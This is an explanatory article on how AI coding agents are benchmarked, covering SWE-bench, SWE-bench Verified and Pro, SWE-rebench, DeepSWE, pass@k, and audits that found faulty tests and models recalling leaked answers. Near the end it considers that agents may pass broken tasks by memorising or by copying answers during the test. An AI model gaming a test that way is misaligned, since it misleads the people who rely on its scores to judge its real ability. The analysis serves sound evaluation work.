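# How AI Coding Agents and Professional Work by AI Are Measured

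## What coding agents do and what a benchmark measures

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it judges the task finished. The public learns how good these agents are mostly from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of marking the results. A benchmark usually produces a single score, such as 61%, which depends on the tasks chosen, the tools the agent had and who or what did the marking. The same methods are now used for spreadsheets, legal memos and slide decks, but they are easiest to follow in software, where they began.

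### How a software project handles a change

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which holds all its files and the history of every change to them. Anyone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can write an issue, a short report that others then discuss. In one example from GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source code, a reader noticed that blue links on a blue banner were illegible, opened an issue and suggested another background colour.

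Somebody then has to write a patch, the set of edits that makes the change. A pull request is the formal proposal to add the patch to the repository. Reviewers see which lines the patch adds and removes, along with the results of automatic tests, and the project's maintainers (the people who manage it) either merge the patch or reject it. An automatic test is a small program that runs a piece of the software and checks the output. If a function is supposed to add one to every number in a list, a test might give it 1, 2, 3 and check that it returns 2, 3, 4. Benchmark builders rely heavily on these tests because they run in seconds and need no human.

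### One small repair from start to finish

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes the full record of an agent repairing pylint, a program that inspects Python code and warns about problems. Pylint can flag reminders that programmers leave in their code, such as "TODO", and users can choose their own tags. According to the reported issue, a user had chosen "YES" and "???", but pylint flagged only the first.

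The agent used thirteen commands. It created a scratch file containing both reminders and ran pylint on it, which reproduced the fault. It then searched the repository twice for "--notes", the name of the option, but both searches failed because the search tool read the leading dashes as one of its own settings. A search for "notes" gave 24 matches, nine of them in the file containing the pattern that pylint uses to recognise tags. The pattern required a "word boundary" after the tag, but there is none between a question mark and a colon. The agent rewrote the end of the pattern, ran pylint again, saw both warnings, deleted its scratch file and submitted the patch.

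The patch then passed the benchmark's hidden tests, which the agent never sees. It differs from the reference solution, the fix that a human wrote. The human's pattern accepts a tag only if a colon, white space or the end of the text comes next, while the agent's accepts any punctuation there. A comment opening with four question marks would therefore trigger a warning under the agent's version but not under the human's. The tests did not cover that case, so both patches count as correct.

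### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

A language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The software around it that supplies tools, instructions and limits is called the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness and model work together in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as one that runs a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt grows with every round, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness condenses the history when it gets too long.

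In the pylint repair, the model supplied the plan, the diagnosis and the new pattern. The harness supplied the search command, a viewer that shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and an editor that rejects changes that break the code's syntax. These tools made a large difference to the models of 2024. Using GPT-4 Turbo throughout, Yang and colleagues solved 11% of 300 tasks with a bare command line and 18% with their own harness. Removing only the syntax check lowered the score by three percentage points. A score reported with only the model's name therefore omits part of what produced it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

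### The four parts of a benchmark

Every agent benchmark has a set of tasks, an environment for the agent to work in, a grader, and a rule that turns the grades into one number. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of the labs, describes these parts for dozens of benchmarks in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Four current benchmarks show how much these parts vary. Some use a rubric (a list of written criteria) and a judge model (a language model that grades other models' work).

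| Benchmark | Tasks | Environment | Grader | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 technical jobs | A command line | Automatic tests | Share of attempts that pass, over three runs |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 code changes | Open-source repositories | Tests, and a judge model with a rubric | Zero for a task if any blocking check fails; three runs |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 office workflows | Simulated business apps | Programmed checks on the final state of the apps | Share of objectives met, or zero if the agent breaks a guardrail |
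| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from multi-week business projects | An offline computer holding the project's files | Judge models, with rubrics and side-by-side comparisons | Elo rating, computed from many comparisons |

Graders can be programs, models or people. Anthropic describes programs as fast, cheap and objective, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. It says models can grade open-ended work but need to be checked against human experts, who are the standard for quality but are slow and expensive. What the grader checks also matters. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, checking the airline's database for the reservation is sounder than relying on the report.

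The next sections cover these parts for coding first: where the tasks come from, how their tests fail and their answers leak, how graders might tell whether code is good enough to merge, and how much the harness, the computing budget and chance affect a score. They then turn to professional work, which is harder to grade because no automatic test can pass or fail a whole legal memo. The sections after that cover attempts to put models on a single scale and what a higher number means in the laboratory and at work.

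### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, because models produce somewhat different output each time. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose an agent tries a task ten times and passes three times. Its pass@1 on that task is 0.3. Its pass@5 is the chance that five of the ten attempts, drawn at random, include at least one success. There are 252 ways to draw five attempts, and 21 of them contain no success, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. In general, with n attempts of which c pass, pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A benchmark averages pass@k over its tasks. The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues,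 2021), which warns against the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5. The shortcut gives 0.83 here and is too low on average.

Pass@k overstates how useful a model is unless someone can identify the attempt that worked. One model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when tests could select a correct answer from 100 attempts. When they instead chose the answer to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, which is closer to what a user without tests would get. For work that has to succeed every time, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of individual attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

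Two very different agents can also have the same pass@1 of 50%. One might solve half the tasks every time and never solve the rest, while the other might have an even chance on each task. With ten attempts per task, the first agent would still solve 50% of the tasks, and the second would solve nearly 100%.

### Validity and reliability

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, defines validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. For example, a test of "software engineering" made up entirely of small Python bug fixes might measure bug fixing very well but still be poor evidence of an agent's ability to design a new system.

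One way to check the validity of benchmarks, including coding benchmarks, is to compare them with each other. If two tests both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that the two should also agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of geography. If all the benchmarks correlate equally with each other, the supposed maths tests may be measuring only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

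Reliability means that a rerun would give the same score. Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on the same tasks and found that the average score changed little, but results on individual tasks varied considerably. So an average can be fairly dependable even when nobody can predict which tasks the agent will solve.

A benchmark can reliably produce the same score and still systematically miss part of its target, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes in its survey of evaluation failures. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the same model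 scored 95%. In a rerun under the original conditions, it would probably have scored about 42% again.

### From single functions to professional work

The first widely used tests of this kind were puzzles. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, had 164 hand-written problems, each asking for one Python function, such as one that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. It judged the code by running tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, rather than by comparing it with a reference solution. A correct program can be written in many ways, and the researchers found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, where solutions to existing puzzles were easy to find. OpenAI's Codex model (the company later reused the name for its agent) solved 28.8%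 of the problems on a single attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. By 2024 the best method solved 94.4%, according to Yang and colleagues.

From 2023 researchers began testing agents on whole repositories, most notably with SWE-bench, which asks agents to resolve real issues from open-source projects. Anthropic reported in early 2026 that the best scores on the benchmark's human-checked subset had risen from 40% to above 80% in a year. Both tests are now saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the top for the results to separate them, and neither is among the nine tests in the current Artificial Analysis index. Newer coding benchmarks set tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. Others extend beyond software. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced one of these, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations.

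### Who publishes scores, and why

The laboratories publish scores for their own models, usually on the day they start selling them, and they choose which benchmarks and settings to show. They sometimes publish unfavorable results. In the first GDPval results, OpenAI ranked a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, above its own. But OpenAI also wrote the test, and it reported that it had successfully trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on it. Developers also tune their harnesses against public benchmarks, often with little understanding of the results. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) describes engineers at the start of such work watching a score move by a few points with no idea why.

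Benchmark authors want people to use their test, which gives them a reason to keep it hard and the comparisons fair. The academic team behind SWE-bench runs a separate ranking in which every model gets the same minimal harness and a command line, because entries in the main ranking had come to combine models with elaborate systems built around them. Members of that team also built SWE-agent, so they have competed on their own benchmark. Some authors are companies with a commercial interest, such as Zapier, which wrote the AutomationBench tasks and sells software that automates office workflows.

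Independent testers such as Artificial Analysis run every model under the same conditions and publish their prompts and criteria. They have no model to promote, but they do promote their rankings. Artificial Analysis calls its index more useful than any other combined measure "in existence today". Their figures are usually better than the laboratories' own for comparing two models. A laboratory's figure for its own model may well be higher without any cheating, because the laboratory may have used a harness that suits the model better or let it think for longer.

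## Building coding tasks from the history of real projects

Most well-known coding benchmarks take their tasks from work that programmers have already finished. A merged pull request records the original code, the requested change and the change the maintainers accepted, and it often includes tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presented a method for turning thousands of these records into benchmark tasks, and most later benchmarks alter one or two of its steps.

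### From pull request to task

The team started with popular Python packages, because widely used projects tend to have better documentation and more tests. It collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 of them and kept as candidates the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. Scripts could check these criteria, for instance by looking for phrases such as "fixes #24" in the pull request and for the word "test" in the names of the changed files.

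The scripts then split each pull request in two. Edits to test files became the hidden tests, and all other edits became the reference solution. The agent's instructions are the text of the issue, plus any comments posted before work on the fix began, since later comments might reveal the answer.

A repository stores every earlier version of a project, so restoring the code to its state before the fix is easy, but getting old code to run is harder. Each version needs the right release of Python and of every package it uses, and the researchers worked these out by hand for each release of each project. They then installed the old code, added the new tests and ran them, before applying the human fix and running the same tests again.

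SWE-bench dropped a candidate task if anything failed to install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. It also dropped tasks whose tests called a function that the developer had invented for the fix, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about 2.5% of the pull requests.

These filters exclude work that has no linked issue or no new tests. The tasks that remain are mostly small repairs inside large projects. The median issue is 140 words long, the code runs to almost 400,000 lines, and the human fix changes about 15 of them, usually in a single function. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the tasks, so more than a third of the score depends on one project.

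### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a task from SymPy, a Python package for algebra, as a sound example. A user had reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The human fix came with a test that gives kernS this text and checks that it returns the right formula. The test fails on the old code because of the crash and passes on the repaired code. This makes it a fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the agent has solved the reported problem.

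Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, check that the agent has not broken something that used to work. For example, an agent might make kernS handle this one formula but garble others, and only pass-to-pass tests could catch that.

The agent has to pass every test in both groups. Let F be a task's fail-to-pass tests and P its pass-to-pass tests. Let r(t) be 1 if test t passes with the agent's patch in place, and 0 if it fails or does not run. Then

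solved = min r(t), over all tests t in F ∪ P

A task's score is 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. Tests that fail after the human fix do not count, whether or not they passed before it.

There is no partial credit, so a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests scores the same as an empty one. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test, and in 60% of tasks only one test checks whether the repair itself is right. That test can be too narrow and reject good patches, or too loose and accept flawed ones, such as the pylint patch in the previous section that would have flagged a row of question marks.

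### One task from issue to verdict

Sphinx is a program that produces documentation for software. In the task sphinx-8713, a user had reported that its napoleon extension formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when the setting napoleon_use_param was on. The user pointed to the suspect code and included examples that reproduced the fault. Napoleon's code for the "Parameters" section checks the setting before formatting, and the human fix made the code for "Other Parameters" do the same.

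Jimenez and colleagues gave this task to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained. It received the issue and the full contents of the files that the human had changed, about 1,500 lines in all. Unlike an agent in the current sense, it had to write a patch without running anything. It found the right function, but its patch formatted the section as if the setting were always on.

To grade the patch, the evaluation program restored and installed the old code, added the hidden tests, applied the patch and ran the tests. One test switches the setting off and compares the resulting documentation with the correct text. That test failed, so the task counted as unsolved. The patch would probably have fixed the fault for the user who reported it, but it would have introduced a new fault for anyone with the setting off.

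### SWE-bench Verified: asking developers to check the tasks

Scripts did most of the selection for SWE-bench, but they could not check whether an issue contained enough information for somebody to pass the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid fix. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale.

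Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might be unfair. In all, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review, which left about 540. From these, OpenAI included as many as possible that would need more than an hour of work, then picked the rest at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new set. Part of the rise comes from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as expected if the review removed nearly impossible tasks. The review also removed some solvable tasks, and OpenAI calls its own filter "overzealous". If GPT-4o solved a third of the tasks that were kept and 16% overall, it must have solved roughly 8% of the discarded ones.

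The review could remove bad tasks but could not make the rest more varied or difficult. Django's share grew to 231 of the 500 tasks, by the programmer Simon Willison's count. The reviewers estimated that 196 tasks would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 was solving 97.0% of the tasks, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). OpenAI had already stopped using the set because of faulty tests and leaked answers, as it explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

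### SWE-bench Pro: larger changes and less familiar code

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, when most top models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets. Anyone can download the public set, which has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. The held-out set, which stays private, has 858 tasks from 12 similar repositories. If a laboratory tunes its model to the public tasks, the model should do noticeably worse on the held-out ones. The commercial set has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups, and Scale AI publishes models' scores on this set but not the code.

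Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the answers to *SWE-Bench Pro* out of training data by building its public and held-out sets only from projects with copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These licences let anybody use the code, but people who distribute software built from it must generally release their own source code on the same terms. The researchers expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. This is a guess, since the code is on the open web and companies could still train on it. OpenAI later found signs of leaked answers in the public set, though they were rarer than in Verified.

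Private code is a safer choice because a model is much less likely to have seen it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks but 17.8% of the commercial ones, which come from startups' private code. It treats the commercial figure as more realistic. Some of the gap could come from the model's familiarity with the public code, but the two sets share no repositories, so the startups' code may simply be harder to work on.

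The tasks are also much larger. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines in 1.7 files in the original SWE-bench. Deng and colleagues left out edits of up to about ten lines, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines. They also capped each repository at about 100 tasks so that no project could dominate the score as Django does in SWE-bench.

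Large changes make hidden tests harder to use fairly. A test for a new feature usually has to call it by name, and the agent cannot know which name the developer chose. The original SWE-bench used filters meant to exclude such tasks. SWE-bench Pro keeps them, and each prompt includes a rewritten problem description, a list of human-written requirements and, where the tests need them, the names of functions and classes.

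One task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to create a web page for every book. The agent must add Google Books as a backup source of book information. Under the requirements, the new function must be named stage_from_google_books, and the software must log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns several results for it. The requirements describe the behaviour that the tests check but include no code.

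In one comparison, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions that use different names. This probably explains much of the drop, but the requirements also specify details that an agent would otherwise have to work out, such as whether to replace a book's existing source records or add to them. A score on SWE-bench Pro therefore mostly reflects how well an agent carries out a detailed specification. Deng and colleagues say their main results do not measure how well an agent resolves ambiguity.

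Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* now estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### SWE-rebench: new tasks every month

Any fixed set of public tasks becomes less trustworthy as it ages, because newer models may have trained on the answers. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that others could rerun their method on newer pull requests, but somebody still had to get each project running by hand. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), from the cloud computing company Nebius, automated that step.

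SWE-rebench began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 repositories, and filters similar to SWE-bench's left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's instructions and configuration files and wrote a recipe for installing it. If the recipe failed, the model read the error messages and tried to correct it. It found a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The result was 21,336 tasks, about nine times as many as in SWE-bench, from 3,468 repositories.

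Most of these tasks are for training models. The benchmark uses a smaller selection, which grew from 294 tasks to 860 by June 2026, with a new batch every month, according to Andriushchenko (2026). Nebius' *SWE-rebench* reports that the ranking uses model release dates to track possible contamination. The benchmark needs new tasks because older ones can appear in the training data of newer models.

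Automation makes quality harder to control. The team trained a model on the reviewers' ratings from SWE-bench Verified and used it to rate the new tasks. On 413 examples set aside for checking, the model matched the human label on whether the tests were fair 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On whether the issue was clear, it matched 79% of the time, slightly less than the 80% for always giving the more common answer.

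In the February 2026 round, which predates the current models, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% on 57 new tasks and GPT-5.2 came second with 64.4%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*. One task is worth almost two percentage points, so the order of the two models means very little. Rounds are also difficult to compare, since one month's tasks may be harder than another's.

### Languages other than Python

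SWE-bench, SWE-bench Verified and the SWE-rebench ranking contain only Python tasks, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would do on a phone app or an operating system. The SWE-bench team has since published SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine languages. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) lists these as C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Multi-SWE-bench, from a different group, has 1,632 tasks in seven languages. The SWE-bench team also offers a Multimodal set of 480 tasks whose issues include visual elements.

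The method carries over with little change. Builders need new installation instructions and new programs to read the test results, but they can sort the tests into the same two groups.

Deng and colleagues found that most models did better on the Python and Go tasks in SWE-bench Pro than on those in JavaScript and TypeScript, the benchmark's other two languages. In JavaScript and TypeScript, some models solved more than 30% of the tasks and others almost none. Success rates also varied widely between projects, and each language's tasks come from different projects, so some of the difference between languages may be due to the projects.

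### DeepSWE: new tasks in existing projects

DeepSWE, which the company Datacurve released in 2026, consists of 113 new tasks written for existing open-source projects rather than taken from their history. The research group Epoch AI notes that the resulting changes were never submitted to those projects. A model therefore cannot have learned the answer from a project's later code, as it might if the task came from an old pull request.

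Writing new tasks also let Datacurve write new tests. The tests in a pull request check one particular fix and often depend on its details. Datacurve's *DeepSWE* reports that its checks follow the behaviour described in the prompt and accept any solution that behaves correctly, whatever names its code uses. The reference solution is not used in grading. Since version 1.1, released in June, the grading program has moved the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project before running the checks, so the agent's other changes to its working environment cannot affect the result.

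Datacurve reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. The tasks cover five languages and 91 repositories, and most repositories contribute only one task. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Datacurve's James Shi contrasted this with SWE-bench Pro, which draws many more tasks from about forty repositories. Familiarity with a few projects therefore gives a model little advantage on DeepSWE. The drawback of writing everything by hand is a small set, in which each task counts for almost a full percentage point of the score.

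Datacurve, which sells training data for coding models, promoted DeepSWE as better than SWE-bench Pro at telling the leading models apart. At launch, GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of its nearest competitor, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. By September 2026 the top two models in Datacurve's own ranking were nearly tied, with GPT-6 Astra at 74.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8%. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects scores from many sources, also lists higher scores that laboratories measured themselves. The highest is 79.0%, which Meta reported for Muse Wonder Full in October. Datacurve runs every model in the same minimal harness, but LLM Reference has no record of which harness Meta used, so the five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra may not come entirely from the model.

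## Faulty tests and leaked answers

Unfair hidden tests and leaked answers affect both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI recommended each in turn, audited each in 2026, and then advised against relying on it.

Scores on both had risen quickly. The table shows leading published results, though the harnesses differed. The 2025 figure for SWE-bench Pro comes from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, and those for April and June 2026 come from a comparison by R&D World.

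| Date | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% (GPT-4o) | not yet released |
| August–September 2025 | 74.9% | 23.3% (GPT-5) |
| February 2026 | 80.9% | – |
| April 2026 | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 77.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| June 2026 | 95.5% (Claude Mythos 5) | 80.3% (Claude Mythos 5) |
| September 2026 | 97.0% (Claude Opus 5) | – |

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

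In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only six points, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had material faults.

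In 49 of the audited tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict because they required details of one particular solution. One of these tasks concerns pylint's tool for drawing diagrams of code, which ignored "type hints", the notes programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who fixed this wrote a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests start by loading a function of that name. The issue never mentions the name. If a patch does the same job with a differently named function, the tests crash before they check any diagrams. SWE-bench's original filters and the 2024 review were both meant to remove tasks like this.

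Another 26 tasks (18.8%) had tests for features that the issue did not describe. For example, one pull request to SymPy, the algebra package, fixed three separately reported faults in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The agent sees only one of the three reports, but the tests cover all three faults. Models often fixed the fault they were told about and failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other problems.

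The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had often failed, and unfair tests are concentrated among those. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so at least that share of the full set is faulty. The audit was also less likely to find tests so loose that wrong patches pass, because o3 would have solved those tasks consistently and nobody would have reviewed them.

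Claude Mythos Preview must have passed many of the 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI had judged "extremely difficult or impossible". If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was just below that, but six weeks later Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%.

### What three models remembered

OpenAI already had a clue about how this could happen, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter named edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is correct according to Django's release notes. A developer working from the issue and the old code would not have had those notes.

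To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the issue, the reference solution and the tests, and over 15 turns it could change its questions and tactics to draw out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the other model, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

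In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and reproduced details of the issue and the exact fix, including the line numbers. The fix changes the end of the pattern Django uses to recognise valid usernames, so that it no longer accepts a name followed by a line break.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and a fragment of an issue about a needless database query that runs when the username is missing. It named the right class and method and gave the new condition, which also covers a missing password. Passwords don't appear in the fragment, so the model probably didn't just guess the condition.

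When asked about Astropy, a package for astronomers, Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function, and quoted a comment and the lines of code that the fix removed. This is weaker evidence of a leaked answer, because the quoted lines are the old code. An agent sees that code when it attempts the task, and a model could have learned it from any copy of Astropy.

OpenAI reports that all three models could recall the fix or the exact wording of the issue for "certain tasks", but does not say how many. The probe therefore shows that contamination exists, but not how much it raises scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same probe had found rarer and milder contamination.

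### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation lasted less than five months. After scores on Pro's public set rose rapidly, OpenAI audited that benchmark too and published the results in July 2026. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents then investigated each flagged task inside its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a parallel review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 tasks (34.1%) were classed as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI did not name a replacement.

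OpenAI sorted most of the faults into four types. Three of them lower scores by making good patches fail, and one raises scores. The first example below is the pylint task from Verified, and the one about spaces comes from The Decoder's report. The other two come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later repair of the benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
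| Tests too strict | A patch passes only if its function has one particular name | Lowers them |
| Requirements missing from the prompt | A program should list an app as "Sample", but the prompt does not say to drop the ending from "Sample.app" | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt asks for one space and the test for two | Lowers them |
| Tests too loose | The tests check only how a cache handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Raises them |

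The two reviews differed most on loose tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike this benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model. But others had also found problems. In May 2026, Datacurve reported that Pro's graders had given the wrong verdict in about 32% of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve also had an interest, since it was launching DeepSWE, a competing benchmark. Its figure counts attempts, while OpenAI's 30% counts tasks, so the closeness of the two figures is partly a coincidence.

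### How the benchmarks' authors responded

The most convincing confirmation came from Scale AI itself. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a second version of the benchmark that repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. These tasks make up 66% of the original, but that figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because it includes every task whose own files changed, however slightly. In 223 tasks, the team changed only the grading files, for example so that the grader would run only the few tests it needed instead of the whole project's.

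Most of the other repairs were short additions to the instructions that stated something the tests already checked. The team gave each edited instruction to an engineer who had never seen the task or its solution, and kept the edit only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. The team also found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests, a fault that raises scores and is not among OpenAI's four types. Automated reviews can also be too harsh. After the last round, which used AI reviewers, the engineers left 43 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged.

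Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Some of the failures on the old version therefore came from flaws in the benchmark. For example, no model setup had solved the "Sample.app" task before the repair, but all five systems that the researchers tried solved it afterwards. However, the new instructions give agents more information than the old ones did, and the models may have trained on the solutions, which were public before the models came out. Dan and colleagues say their repair does not prevent memorisation.

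Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, responded to the first audit in April, in the Hacker News discussion of OpenAI's article. He said Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but that anyone with a lower score still had room to grow. That is fair if the model that reached 93.9% did so by repairing software. But if it remembered some of the answers, a developer trying to match its score is partly trying to build a model that remembers Django's code.

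### How can a model pass a broken task?

If about 30% of Pro's 731 tasks are broken, there are 219 broken tasks and 512 sound ones. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. Even a model that solved every sound task would need another 75 passes, and these could come only from broken tasks. In general, for N tasks, a score s and a broken share b,

passes on broken tasks ≥ N × (s + b − 1)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. The result depends heavily on the audit. It is 56 with the 200 broken tasks that OpenAI's agents found and 105 with the 249 that its engineers found. It is also a minimum. If the model solved 90% of the sound tasks, it must have passed 126 of the broken ones, which is more than half. For GPT-5.5, at 58.6%, the formula gives a negative number, so nothing follows.

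Claude Opus 5's score of 97.0% on Verified means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the faulty group, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks with known faults.

Loose tests are the simplest explanation for these passes, since they make tasks easier to pass, but they do not explain all of them. By the agents' count, about 30 of Pro's broken tasks have loose tests, which leaves at least 26 of the 56 passes unexplained. By the engineers' count, about 69 tasks have loose tests, which leaves at least 36 of the 105 passes unexplained. On Verified, 75 of the 82 faulty tasks have tests that are too strict or that cover unstated features, so at least 60 of Claude Opus 5's passes were on tasks where the fault should have made passing harder.

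A model might still pass a broken task by remembering the missing detail, guessing it or copying it from somewhere during the test. An agent that studies a project's conventions, for example, may well guess the function name its developers chose. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions for 27 tasks. On 18 of them, every model setup they had tried had failed, but at least one setup had passed each of the other nine despite the fault.

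Testers could check each explanation. If the tests are loose, an engineer who reads the passing patch, or runs stricter tests on it, will find that the patch is incomplete. If the agent copied the answer, the record of its actions should show this, and the passes should disappear when testers cut off access to the answer. If the model remembered a name, it will keep using that name across attempts, whereas a guessed name will probably vary. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) tests for memory by giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions and measuring how much its answers differ. But answers can also match because some repairs have only one natural form. Many competent programmers would write the same small change to Django's username pattern without needing to remember it.

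### Do scores mostly reflect memory?

Examples like Gemini's raise the question of whether high scores on Verified are mostly recall. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. To measure recall, it first gave each model the issues a piece at a time, without access to the code, and experts noted any correct details that the model had not been told. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

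The 65% figure should be treated with some caution because it includes cases in which the model only named the right file or function, which is often possible without having seen the task. *Cross-Context Verification* cites earlier work by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for files from outside the benchmark.

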